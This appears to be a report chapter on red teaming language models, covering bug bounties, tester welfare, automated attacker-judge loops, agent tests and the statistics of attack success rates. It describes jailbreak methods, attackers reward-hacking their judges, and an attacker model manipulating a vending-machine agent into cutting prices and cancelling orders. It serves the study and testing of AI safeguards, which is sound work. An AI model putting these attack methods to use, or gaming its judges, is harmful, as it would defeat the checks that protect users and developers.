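Companies can also offer a bug bounty, a payment to outsiders who find faults. OpenAI announced one for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*, participants had to find a single prompt that defeated the safeguards on all five of OpenAI's biosecurity questions. OpenAI invited trusted specialists and considered applications from other researchers with relevant experience. The bounty covered only the version of the model in OpenAI's Codex desktop application.

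The narrow target suits this danger because a universal jailbreak can be reused and shared, whereas a trick that works for one question may be of little use for the next. Paying for one difficult result also gives participants no reason to submit hundreds of easy variations, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did. However, the contest would provide no evidence about fraud or other ways of using the same model. If nobody won, the safeguards might be strong, or the best attackers might have spent their time elsewhere.

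### The strain on testers

A tester who plays a romance scammer may spend all day inventing ways to manipulate a lonely person. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red teaming with content moderation, whose workers can suffer psychologically from repeatedly reviewing harmful posts. Red teamers face an additional strain because they help create the disturbing material, often by playing a role.

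*AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, reports that the better testers were at attacking a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output. Some found it easier to work from a prepared list of prompts, and one said this let them think, "okay, I didn't come up with this".

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists ways organisers can reduce the strain, including content warnings, breaks, the right to opt out, checks on mood and a choice of topics. In Anthropic's early exercise, reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they could talk to one another and to the researchers in a group chat. In an optional survey, they generally reported few negative emotions. However, people who found the work upsetting may have quit the exercise or ignored the survey, and the survey could not detect effects that appeared much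 later.

Letting testers avoid subjects can also leave gaps in what an exercise covers. If nobody on a team wants to test for child abuse material, the organiser has to find willing specialists with proper support or report that the team did not test for it. Automation only partly reduces people's exposure to disturbing material. Feffer and colleagues used simulated testers in their 2026 experiment, but still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the results.

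### Useful testing or a show of safety

Critics accept that red teaming finds faults, but many doubt that companies' accounts of it should reassure anyone. In their 2024 comparison, Feffer and colleagues found problems reported in all six exercises, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three published examples of the harmful behaviour, none published its full cost, and there was no standard for what to report. The researchers concluded that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

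The release of every model proves little by itself, since a developer may have fixed the faults first. Outsiders often could not tell, because companies gave few details of their fixes and had no agreed way of reporting whether they worked. The testers' position adds to the doubt, since a company's own team may hesitate to recommend stopping a release and an outside team usually has no power to stop one. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's release, but it was acting on its capability threshold for cyberattacks.

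Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024), in *Red Teaming AI*, warn that red teaming could become a rubber stamp for companies' products. They want companies to explain who set the targets, why they chose the testers and what counted as success, and they want independent oversight of the process. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers concentrate on technical flaws in models and neglect broader questions about whether a system is a sound solution to its intended problem.

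Developers reply that red teaming can discover failures but cannot certify that none remain. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They therefore aim to make attacks more expensive, ideally costing more than an attacker could gain. Ahmad and colleagues also say that red teaming cannot solve every problem and that its results can become outdated as a system changes. Critics still see value in the practice. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

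This reply explains convincingly what red teaming can do, but it also strengthens the case for disclosure. If a company announces that 50 experts found no serious way to misuse its model, readers cannot judge the claim without knowing what the experts looked for, how long they had and which safeguards were on. Feffer and colleagues list questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including how much risk is acceptable, whether testers' resources resemble a real attacker's, and who is responsible for fixing the problems testers find. A company has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but it could publish the cost of an exercise and the risks left untested without giving attackers much help.

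## Automated attackers and stress testing at scale

Anthropic's human testers made almost 39,000 attacks in its 2022 exercise. That year, researchers at DeepMind had one language model write 500,000 test questions for another and used a classifier to check the answers. Automated testing can reach this scale because each attempt takes a little computing time and doesn't need a paid tester. A company can also repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

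### How the loop works

Automated red teaming uses three programs. The *attacker*, usually a language model, writes an input meant to achieve a forbidden goal. The *target*, the system under test, answers it. The *judge* scores how fully the answer achieves the goal. The attacker then uses the score, and often the answer, to write its next attempt.

Suppose the invented chat service tells the attacker to obtain a message asking a deceived widow for money. The target refuses the first request, and the judge scores the refusal 0 out of 10. The attacker rewords the request and gets a love letter that doesn't ask for money, which the judge scores 3. The attacker keeps revising that request until an answer scores high enough or it runs out of attempts.

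A search like this doesn't change the attacker model. Developers can also train the attacker with a learning algorithm that adjusts its weights so that it writes high-scoring attempts more often. Training takes more resources, but developers can then reuse the attacker for other goals and against other models.

Many models refuse to write attacks, so some testers use an open-weight model that has been modified not to refuse. The target model must be the right version, with a known set of safeguards switched on. The judge needs an exact definition of failure because it will apply that definition thousands of times unsupervised.

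Feedback can make an automated attacker much more successful. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful goals. Against Claude Opus 4.8, an attacker that used feedback to guide its search achieved 8.5% of the goals, while fixed disguises such as encodings worked in only 0.17% of 46,956 attempts. A single persuasive rewording, made without feedback, came much closer to the search. Against Claude Fable 5.1, the rewording succeeded on 7.6% of goals and the search on 8.8%.

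### The first experiments

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to set out this approach. The researchers tested a DeepMind chatbot for offensive replies. They prompted the attacker model to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and a smaller model, trained to recognise offensive remarks in conversation, classified the chatbot's replies. Of the 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

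They then tried to raise that percentage. One method showed the attacker a few of its earlier questions, mostly ones that had worked. Another trained it to imitate the successful ones. The most effective was reinforcement learning, in which the attacker writes questions, is rewarded based on the judge's score, and gradually shifts towards questions that get higher rewards. The best attacker trained this way drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". These were variations on one successful question, about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

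### How the loop goes wrong

The 40% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many separate faults the chatbot had. Perez and colleagues penalized the attacker for drifting too far from its original way of writing. Weakening this penalty raised the success rate but reduced the variety of its attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes a later method in which one model brainstorms many different goals and developers then train an attacker to achieve each of them.

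The attacker can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, because it earns the same reward for a false alarm as for a real failure. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a reply from the target that received a toxicity probability of 0.987, although it only explained politely that cats cannot be friends with humans.

Franco checked for such errors by giving every apparent success to a panel of five models from five companies and counting it only if at least four classified the answer as harmful. Between 15.5% and 93.8% of the apparent successes met this standard, depending on the target and the type of attack. Within the panel, GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% of the answers as harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash classified only 20% as harmful. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only judge in the experiment on red-teaming instructions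 described earlier, so a different judge might have counted many more successes there.

People can find the judge's false alarms by reading the flagged answers, but a real failure that the judge misses stays among thousands of answers that nobody reads. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which the judge flags an answer, then having people or other classifiers check the larger set of flagged answers.

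Automated attackers can also have goals that are too narrow. Many learn from a general content-safety classifier, so they look only for what that classifier recognises. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that such an attacker might produce only profanity, even if the classifier can detect other harms. They add that these classifiers' training data contains few examples of malicious software or stolen data.

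### Attackers in current use

Microsoft's PyRIT is an open-source toolkit for building the loop from ready-made parts. It includes collections of test prompts, converters that translate or encode them, strategies for single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and scorers for text and images. A tester can change the target or the judge without rebuilding the rest. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose Microsoft team developed PyRIT, use it to cover more risks than people could test by hand and to repeat attacks often enough to estimate how reliably they work.

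Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train an attacker that would accept any goal described in plain words. A large model first expanded the description into specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a checklist for the judge. The attacker, a small open-weight model (Qwen3-8B), then used these materials to write attacks. During training, it received a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a properly formatted failure, and −0.2 if no attack could be extracted from its output.

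Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the goals it had practised, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on new ones. These pairs of figures are not directly comparable because a language model judged the practised goals and fixed detection programs judged the new ones. Even so, much of what the attacker learned did not carry over to new goals. It never succeeded on some of them, partly because the model that expanded the descriptions had changed the goals so much that they no longer matched what the detection programs checked for.

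Padmakumar and colleagues also encountered the older problems when they trained an attacker on one goal with one fixed detector. The attacker wrote simpler attacks and exploited the detector more. Varied prompts and checklists largely prevented this. A separate reward for variety helped in some runs and ruined others.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker it keeps for internal use, at the same time as a group of defending models. Training rewarded GPT-Red for causing a real failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack while still completing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could win by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. By the end it could defeat nearly every model OpenAI tried, up to and including GPT-5.5.

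OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The published results mostly concern prompt injection, where the attacker is usually an outsider rather than the user. OpenAI has also used GPT-Red to write jailbreaks for testing GPT-6 Astra against misuse.

### Why some attackers stay out of training

A model that resists the attacks it trained on may have learned only to recognise those attacks. Suppose the chat service trains its model on 10,000 disguised requests for scam messages, all from one attacker that often sets them in a novel. The model might learn to refuse romantic scenes in novels and still help a scammer who claims to be writing a play. Testing with the same attacker would not reveal this, so the service needs to test with another attacker whose output it never uses for training.

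OpenAI describes such a test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, risks and safeguards. The test uses a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them from an attacker not used in training. Astra refused far more of the prompts than its predecessor did, but OpenAI notes that the attackers had designed them to defeat older models.

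OpenAI gives one refusal rate for both halves together, but we can still calculate the highest possible failure rate on prompts from the held-out attacker. Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts in the high-risk biology set, so even if all its failures were on the held-out attacker's prompts, it failed on no more than 5.4% of those. In cybersecurity it refused 91.5%, so the limit is 17%. The biology result is good evidence that Astra learned something more general than the training attacker's tricks, but in cybersecurity it could still have a noticeable weakness against unfamiliar ones.

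A held-out attacker still comes from the same company, and may share its designers' assumptions about how people attack. Tests of prompt injection suggest that outsiders' attacks can be harder to resist. In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. On a set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate with 15 attempts was 8.5%. Differences between the scenarios may explain some of the gap.

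### Long conversations and many attempts

Stress tests for persistent users let the attacker hold a conversation and change its approach after reading each answer. OpenAI tested Astra against several such attackers, all held out of training and quite different from the ones used in training. The judge scored answers by whether they could meaningfully help with the harmful request, so a long but useless answer did not count as a failure.

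OpenAI also gave the attackers a budget of attempts and counted the model as successful only if it withheld unsafe help every time, which becomes harder as the budget grows. Astra did better than earlier models, but according to the commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, its worst-case result is still "far from 100%", and anyone determined to jailbreak it will succeed. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the public product, so the results measure the model's own resistance, not how often such an attacker would succeed in ChatGPT.

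Long conversations can also reveal faults that single prompts miss. When Perez and colleagues generated whole dialogues, they found that one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely, and concluded that a system should end such a conversation early. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 over many turns, but that its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been when the aim was to reduce harm to someone already taking a risk.

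### Intent that appears only from context

OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about violence and self-harm in which usually no single message reveals the danger. For example, someone might ask when a public building closes, then which entrances have guards, and later mention a grudge against a person who works there. Together, these messages suggest a planned attack. The model has to recognize the danger from the whole conversation and respond in a way that calms the situation.

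OpenAI runs these conversations both with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. The safeguard addresses a weakness in testing one conversation at a time, which can miss a user who spreads harmless-looking steps over several sessions or accounts. For example, a scammer could ask for a dating profile on Monday and a story about a medical emergency on Friday. Astra improved on its predecessor in every set.

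The judge in such tests needs the same context as the model. If it reads only the last answer, a list of closing times looks harmless. The test set also needs conversations with an innocent explanation, such as an architect asking about entrances. Without them, developers could improve the result by making the model suspicious of everyone.

### Agents that act

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run code, send email or operate a browser. At the chat service, an agent could find lonely people on a dating site, write to them and keep track of their replies. A refusal at the end would be worthless if the agent had already sent 50 messages. The judge therefore has to examine the agent's actions, and testers need a simulated environment where those actions do no damage.

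OpenAI builds its agentic tests from difficult examples in real use and scores the model's actions as well as its final response. Some of the tests involve chats connected to outside services through plugins. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful requests, like asking for help with fraud or planning a violent attack, and at avoiding harmful actions. For cybersecurity, OpenAI now builds simulated environments from records of real use because its earlier, wholly invented ones were less realistic.

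Anthropic separately tests malicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and of agents that operate a computer. Opus 5 did as well as or better than Opus 4.8 overall on Anthropic's agent tests, though the largest gains were against prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a newer model, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models and still helped with harmless and dual-use security work.

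Anthropic also tests whether an agent could run an influence campaign by itself. Anthropic gives the task to the finished Opus 5, which refuses, and to a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which tries but falls well short of the ability needed. If that version had succeeded, the finished model's refusals would be the main thing preventing such a campaign.

An automated attacker can also practise on a copy of an agent before attacking the real one. OpenAI let GPT-Red do this with an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red then got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. A dishonest customer would have similar aims, and the agent's actions cause such losses regardless of what its final message says.

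### What programs find and what people find

In the clearest comparison so far, OpenAI had people and the automated attacker GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios that were not in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. An early version of GPT-Red also found a new class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, so automated attackers can do more than repeat known attacks.

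But people had chosen the scenarios and decided what would count as success, so the comparison shows that GPT-Red was much better at reaching a set goal, not how well either side notices a harm that nobody has listed. The testers who heard GPT-4o imitate a user's voice, for example, were not looking for that fault. A loop set up to find scam messages would have missed it because its judge would not have been set up to score it.

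Programs also write different kinds of test questions than people do. Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with questions from people hired to provoke chatbots. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained attacker and at most 19% from attackers trained by reinforcement learning. People relied more on provocation, while the programs produced more innocent-looking questions that drew an offensive answer. Using only one method would have missed some of the faults.

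Automated searches can take a lot of computing. One part of OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 23 years, not counting the attacker's own computation. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that helped with writing attack software, while four outside companies that combined human experts with automated methods found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. But OpenAI's own testers could often read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and this access may explain the difference more than automation does.

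People are still needed to choose goals and to check what the judge flags. It makes sense for people to explore first and then give their discoveries to an automated attacker, which can try thousands of variations.

### Keeping old failures as tests

Developers add successful attacks to a regression suite, a set of tests that they rerun on every new version to see whether faults they fixed have returned. At the chat service, staff would save the conversation about the widow with the goal, the model's settings and the definition of failure. They would add rewordings, since the model may have learned to refuse only the original text. They would also add harmless requests that look similar, such as one for a genuine love letter, to catch a new version that passes by refusing too much.

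Saved conversations are harder to reuse as tests than single prompts. A new version of the model may answer the second message differently, so that the attacker's third message no longer makes sense. Staff can keep the old replies and test only the final answer, which is easy to repeat but unrealistic. Or they can save the attacker and its goal and run a new conversation each time, but then the result may change because the attacker did something different.

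Franco's results show why developers should repeat their tests on each version. In two types of attack on the same goals, Fable 5.1 failed 8.2% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the older Fable 5. Franco switched to a newer attacker model between the two tests, so the attacker may account for some of the increase. A fixed set of prompts would have avoided this doubt but would have left out attacks that adapt to each model's answers.

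A good result on the suite shows only that known faults have not returned. OpenAI found no important regressions when it reran old jailbreaks on Astra, and systematic variations of established attacks produced no working exploits on its benchmark. But when OpenAI searched for new methods, it found jailbreaks that worked and added defences against them.

Suites also become less useful with age. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of prompt injection because recent models almost always pass them. It also warns against comparing scores from different system cards, since it changes its policies, judges and test data over time. To find out whether a new version of a model is better, developers have to rerun the old version on the same tests with the same judge.

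## Turning test results into a success rate

A developer that runs its stored attacks on a new model gets thousands of answers and has to reduce them to a figure it can compare between versions. The usual figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved. Some developers instead publish the share of cases that the model handled safely, so a safety score of 0.97 corresponds to an ASR of 3%. Both figures depend heavily on which requests are in the test, how many attempts the attacker gets and how often the judge is wrong.

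### Building and running a measurement set

At the invented chat service, staff start from the written rule that defines a romance-scam failure. They collect inputs from real conversations and from the red team's findings, such as the conversation about the widow. They can also have a language model write requests for situations the rule covers but nobody has tried yet. They remove near-duplicates and read the rest to check that a helpful answer to each would break the rule.

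Developers choose the model version, its settings and the active safeguards before running the test set, and keep them unchanged throughout. If the judge counts 36 of 300 goals as achieved, the attack success rate (ASR) is 12%.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two sets of this kind for GPT-Live-1, a model that holds spoken conversations. For one set, OpenAI used recordings from people who had agreed to share them. It removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated the new model's response and evaluated that response for safety. For the other, it generated requests from its own safety policies, aiming at rare situations and at the boundaries of each rule, and turned the text into speech. These are some of the safety scores for GPT-Live-1 and the older voice model that it replaced:

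| Category | Real recordings, old model | Real recordings, new model | Synthetic requests, old model | Synthetic requests, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

On emotional reliance, the new model did much better than the old one with synthetic requests but slightly worse with recordings of real conversations. A developer who tested only with synthetic requests would have missed the decline. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that some users keep trying to steer the model towards unsafe answers.

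### Why hard cases don't show how common a harm is

OpenAI publishes results on a similar collection, called Production Benchmarks, when it releases its main text models. It introduced these tests with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks, because recent models had done so well on its older Standard tests that the scores no longer showed much progress. The newer tests use conversations in several languages, most of them many turns long. A language model judges whether the answer breaks OpenAI's policies. The tests don't include the safeguards around the model.

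OpenAI built the benchmarks around real cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Suppose the chat service's model fails on 20% of a deliberately hard test set. If one in 100,000 of the service's 10 million daily conversations is that hard, there are 100 such conversations a day, and the model fails in about 20 of them. If one in 1,000 is that hard, the same 20% failure rate produces about 2,000 failures a day.

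To estimate how often a model fails in everyday use, a developer needs ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write a new version of the last answer. An automatic judge then checked these answers. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. This forecast covers only the model's behaviour, so developers need other methods to count the people who try to misuse it.

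Choosing cases that an old model handled badly also gives its successor an advantage. Two models might each mishandle 10% of scam requests, with the failures of one independent of the other's. If staff built a test set entirely from the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% on it and the new one about 90%, although neither is safer. OpenAI's selection is clearly less extreme, since the old voice model still scored 0.96 in some categories. But this effect could explain part of the new model's improvement on illicit behaviour, from 0.74 to 0.97 on real recordings. Fresh cases that neither model influenced would give a fairer comparison.

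### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an ASR with the result of a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, doctors care because the figures suggest how other patients would fare. Likewise, an ASR matters as an estimate of how often attacks outside the test would succeed. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, argue that comparisons of ASRs often make a mistake like comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another.

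They define the quantity that an ASR estimates by three things:

- **The success criterion** specifies which answers count as harmful for a given request.
- **The distribution of goals** specifies which harmful requests the test represents, and in what proportions.
- **The conditions** specify what the attacker knows and may do, and with what resources.

A test uses a judge in place of the criterion and a measurement set in place of the distribution. Two ASRs are comparable if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and both tests measure those quantities accurately.

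A badly chosen set of goals can make an ASR almost meaningless. For a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate major providers' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded, depending on the model. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found only one where answering would clearly violate it. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could do something, without asking it to do so. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR of more than 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as success in getting around OpenAI's ban.

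Comparisons between kinds of harm have a related problem. If a model complies with 30% of fraud requests and 10% of hate-speech requests, the fraud requests may have been easier for the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such a comparison reasonable if each set reflects the harmful requests that real users send, because it then compares how often the model complies with each kind in practice.

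The conditions include the model's settings. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning level it offers, because most use happens there, but tests capabilities at the highest level to find their upper limit. A safety score measured at the lowest level might not hold for a user who chooses a higher one.

Safeguards can completely change a model's ASR. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. On a benchmark of requests about evading biosecurity screening, an early variant without the outer classifiers rarely refused, while the variants with full production safeguards refused every request. An ASR for "GPT-6.2 Astra" would therefore mean little without the name of the variant.

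### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *K* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Even a very small *p* can produce a high success rate if the attacker keeps trying:

| Attempts | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.01 |
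|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 392 | 32.4% | 98.1% |

The last row comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. Huang and colleagues invented a jailbreak that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. They tried 49 settings and took eight answers from each, or 392 answers per request. A scoring program picked the most promising answer, and the attack counted as a success if the judge found that answer harmful. For comparison, they took only one answer per request from GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters to add to a request. The reported ASRs were 89% for the new method and 31% for GCG. Because the new method had 392 tries per request and GCG had one, these figures can't show which method is better.

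Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own version of the experiment, with 100 requests and 49 answers at each setting. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed at around 20%, except at the most random settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 was harmful rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough for an attacker with 49 attempts.

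The average success rate of single attempts isn't enough to predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed. Suppose single attempts succeed 20% of the time on each of two models. On the first, a fifth of requests always work and the rest never do, so repeating a request doesn't help. On the second, every request has a one in five chance of working on each attempt, so an attacker who tries it 49 times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

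Repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from the jailbreak comparison, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model, 50 times each. With sampling set to be very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on this model, also with repeated attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the gap means little, but anyone who presents a new jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

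OpenAI's worst-case score for persistent attackers uses the same calculation to find the chance that the model withstands every attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the model withstands *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may succeed more often than the formula predicts. OpenAI reports the score as a function of the number of attempts, which is more useful than a single figure because readers can choose the number that matches the attacker they are worried about.

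Allowing many attempts also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. OpenAI noted about its GPT-5.6 tests that the model and the judge both have to get every attempt right. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on about 40% of goals when the attacker has 50 attempts at each.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

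Let *a* be the true success rate, the share of answers that really meet the criterion for harm. The judge flags some of these harmful answers, according to its true-positive rate (TPR). It also flags some of the harmless answers, which make up a share of 1 − *a*, according to its false-positive rate (FPR). Adding the two gives the ASR that the test will report on average:

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

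Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Attacks on each system actually succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on system A, so the expected ASR is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. Its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30 on system B, so the expected ASR is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. System B looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about its answers.

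Something similar happened when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a jailbreak on two real models, Anthropic's older Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% on Haiku and 40% on Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the order reversed, to 64% and 36%. The researchers also noticed that both kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of answering safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

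If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If the judge behind the chat service's 12% result has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the estimated success rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. Of the 36 answers that the judge flagged, about 22 were probably harmful and 14 harmless, and it probably missed two or three harmful ones.

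To find the error rates, staff have people label a sample of the answers, including some that the judge did not flag. The sample should come from the same model and the same kind of attack, because a judge that does well on plain English may do badly on the garbled text that some jailbreaks produce. If this judge reported an ASR of 3%, the formula would give a negative true rate, which is impossible. That would mean that chance affected the result or that the judge's FPR on these answers is below 5%.

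### Eight judges on the same answers

The correction assumes an agreed definition of harm, but many researchers don't give one. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported an ASR. Of the 76 papers, 23 (30.3%) gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model to determine what was harmful.

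The researchers then tested how much the choice of judge matters. They used GCG to attack Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two older open-weight models, with 520 harmful requests each. Eight automatic judges assessed the same 1,040 answers. One searched for phrases typical of refusals and counted any answer without them as a success. Three were ready-made classifiers. The other four used GPT-4o, prompted to give either a score or a yes-or-no verdict, with or without criteria for harm.

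The first author also labelled every answer and counted 48 as harmful. Comparing each judge with these labels gives its error rates:

| Judge | ASR on Llama 2 | ASR on Llama 3 | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 85% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 94% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 56% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 27% | 4.5% |
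| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 67% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 79% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, score, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 85% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 81% | 0.8% |

The attack success rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%, although the judges agreed unanimously on 928 of the 1,040 answers. Successful attacks were rare, so disagreement about the other 112 answers made a large difference to the rate.

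The problem with systems A and B also occurs with real models. Llama 2 was the weaker model according to the HarmBench classifier, and Llama 3 was weaker according to OpenAI Moderation, but the first author's labels show hardly any difference between them. HarmBench caught 17 of the 22 harmful answers from Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 from Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 harmless answers from Llama 3 and 11 from Llama 2. Most of the 34 seem to have been refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

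A judge's total can also be accurate when many of its individual labels are wrong. With the prompt that asked for a score but gave no criteria, GPT-4o counted 48 successes, exactly as many as the first author. But it had missed 16 harmful answers and flagged 16 harmless ones, so the errors cancelled out. If a developer used this judge to select harmful answers for retraining, a third of the selected answers would be harmless.

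Even the cutoff for a score can matter more than the choice of model. The same prompt used a harm scale from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave the 4.6% in the table, while counting only 5s, as some researchers do, gave 1.3%.

Some of these disagreements are about the meaning of harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as a parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between complying with a request and producing something that could do damage. For weapons or hacking, they counted any real steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, they counted only text that could plausibly cause harm, which excluded obvious jokes.

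One person assigned the labels in this experiment, and another might have chosen different ones, since the three reviewers in Anthropic's early exercise often disagreed with each other. The TPRs and FPRs in the table therefore measure agreement with one careful reader, but the spread between the automatic judges doesn't depend on the labels. The experiment is evidence that the choice of judge can matter, but because it covers only English requests and two old models, it is weaker evidence of how much the choice matters for current systems.

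### How much could be chance

Even with a perfect judge, the chat service would get a slightly different ASR from another 300 requests of the same kind. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If staff repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For 36 successes in 300 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8.8% to 16.2%. This uses Wilson's method, which Wan and colleagues also used and which still gives sensible intervals when successes are rare. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes about four times as many trials.

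The interval doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. If staff apply the earlier correction to both ends, they get a range of about 4.5% to 13.1% for the true rate. This range is still too narrow because it treats the judge's TPR and FPR as exact, though they are also estimated from a limited sample.

A model can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure is therefore about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so the service would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower it to 0.1%. If the service's judge catches only 90% of failures, the limit after 300 trials with no detected failures rises to about 1.1%.

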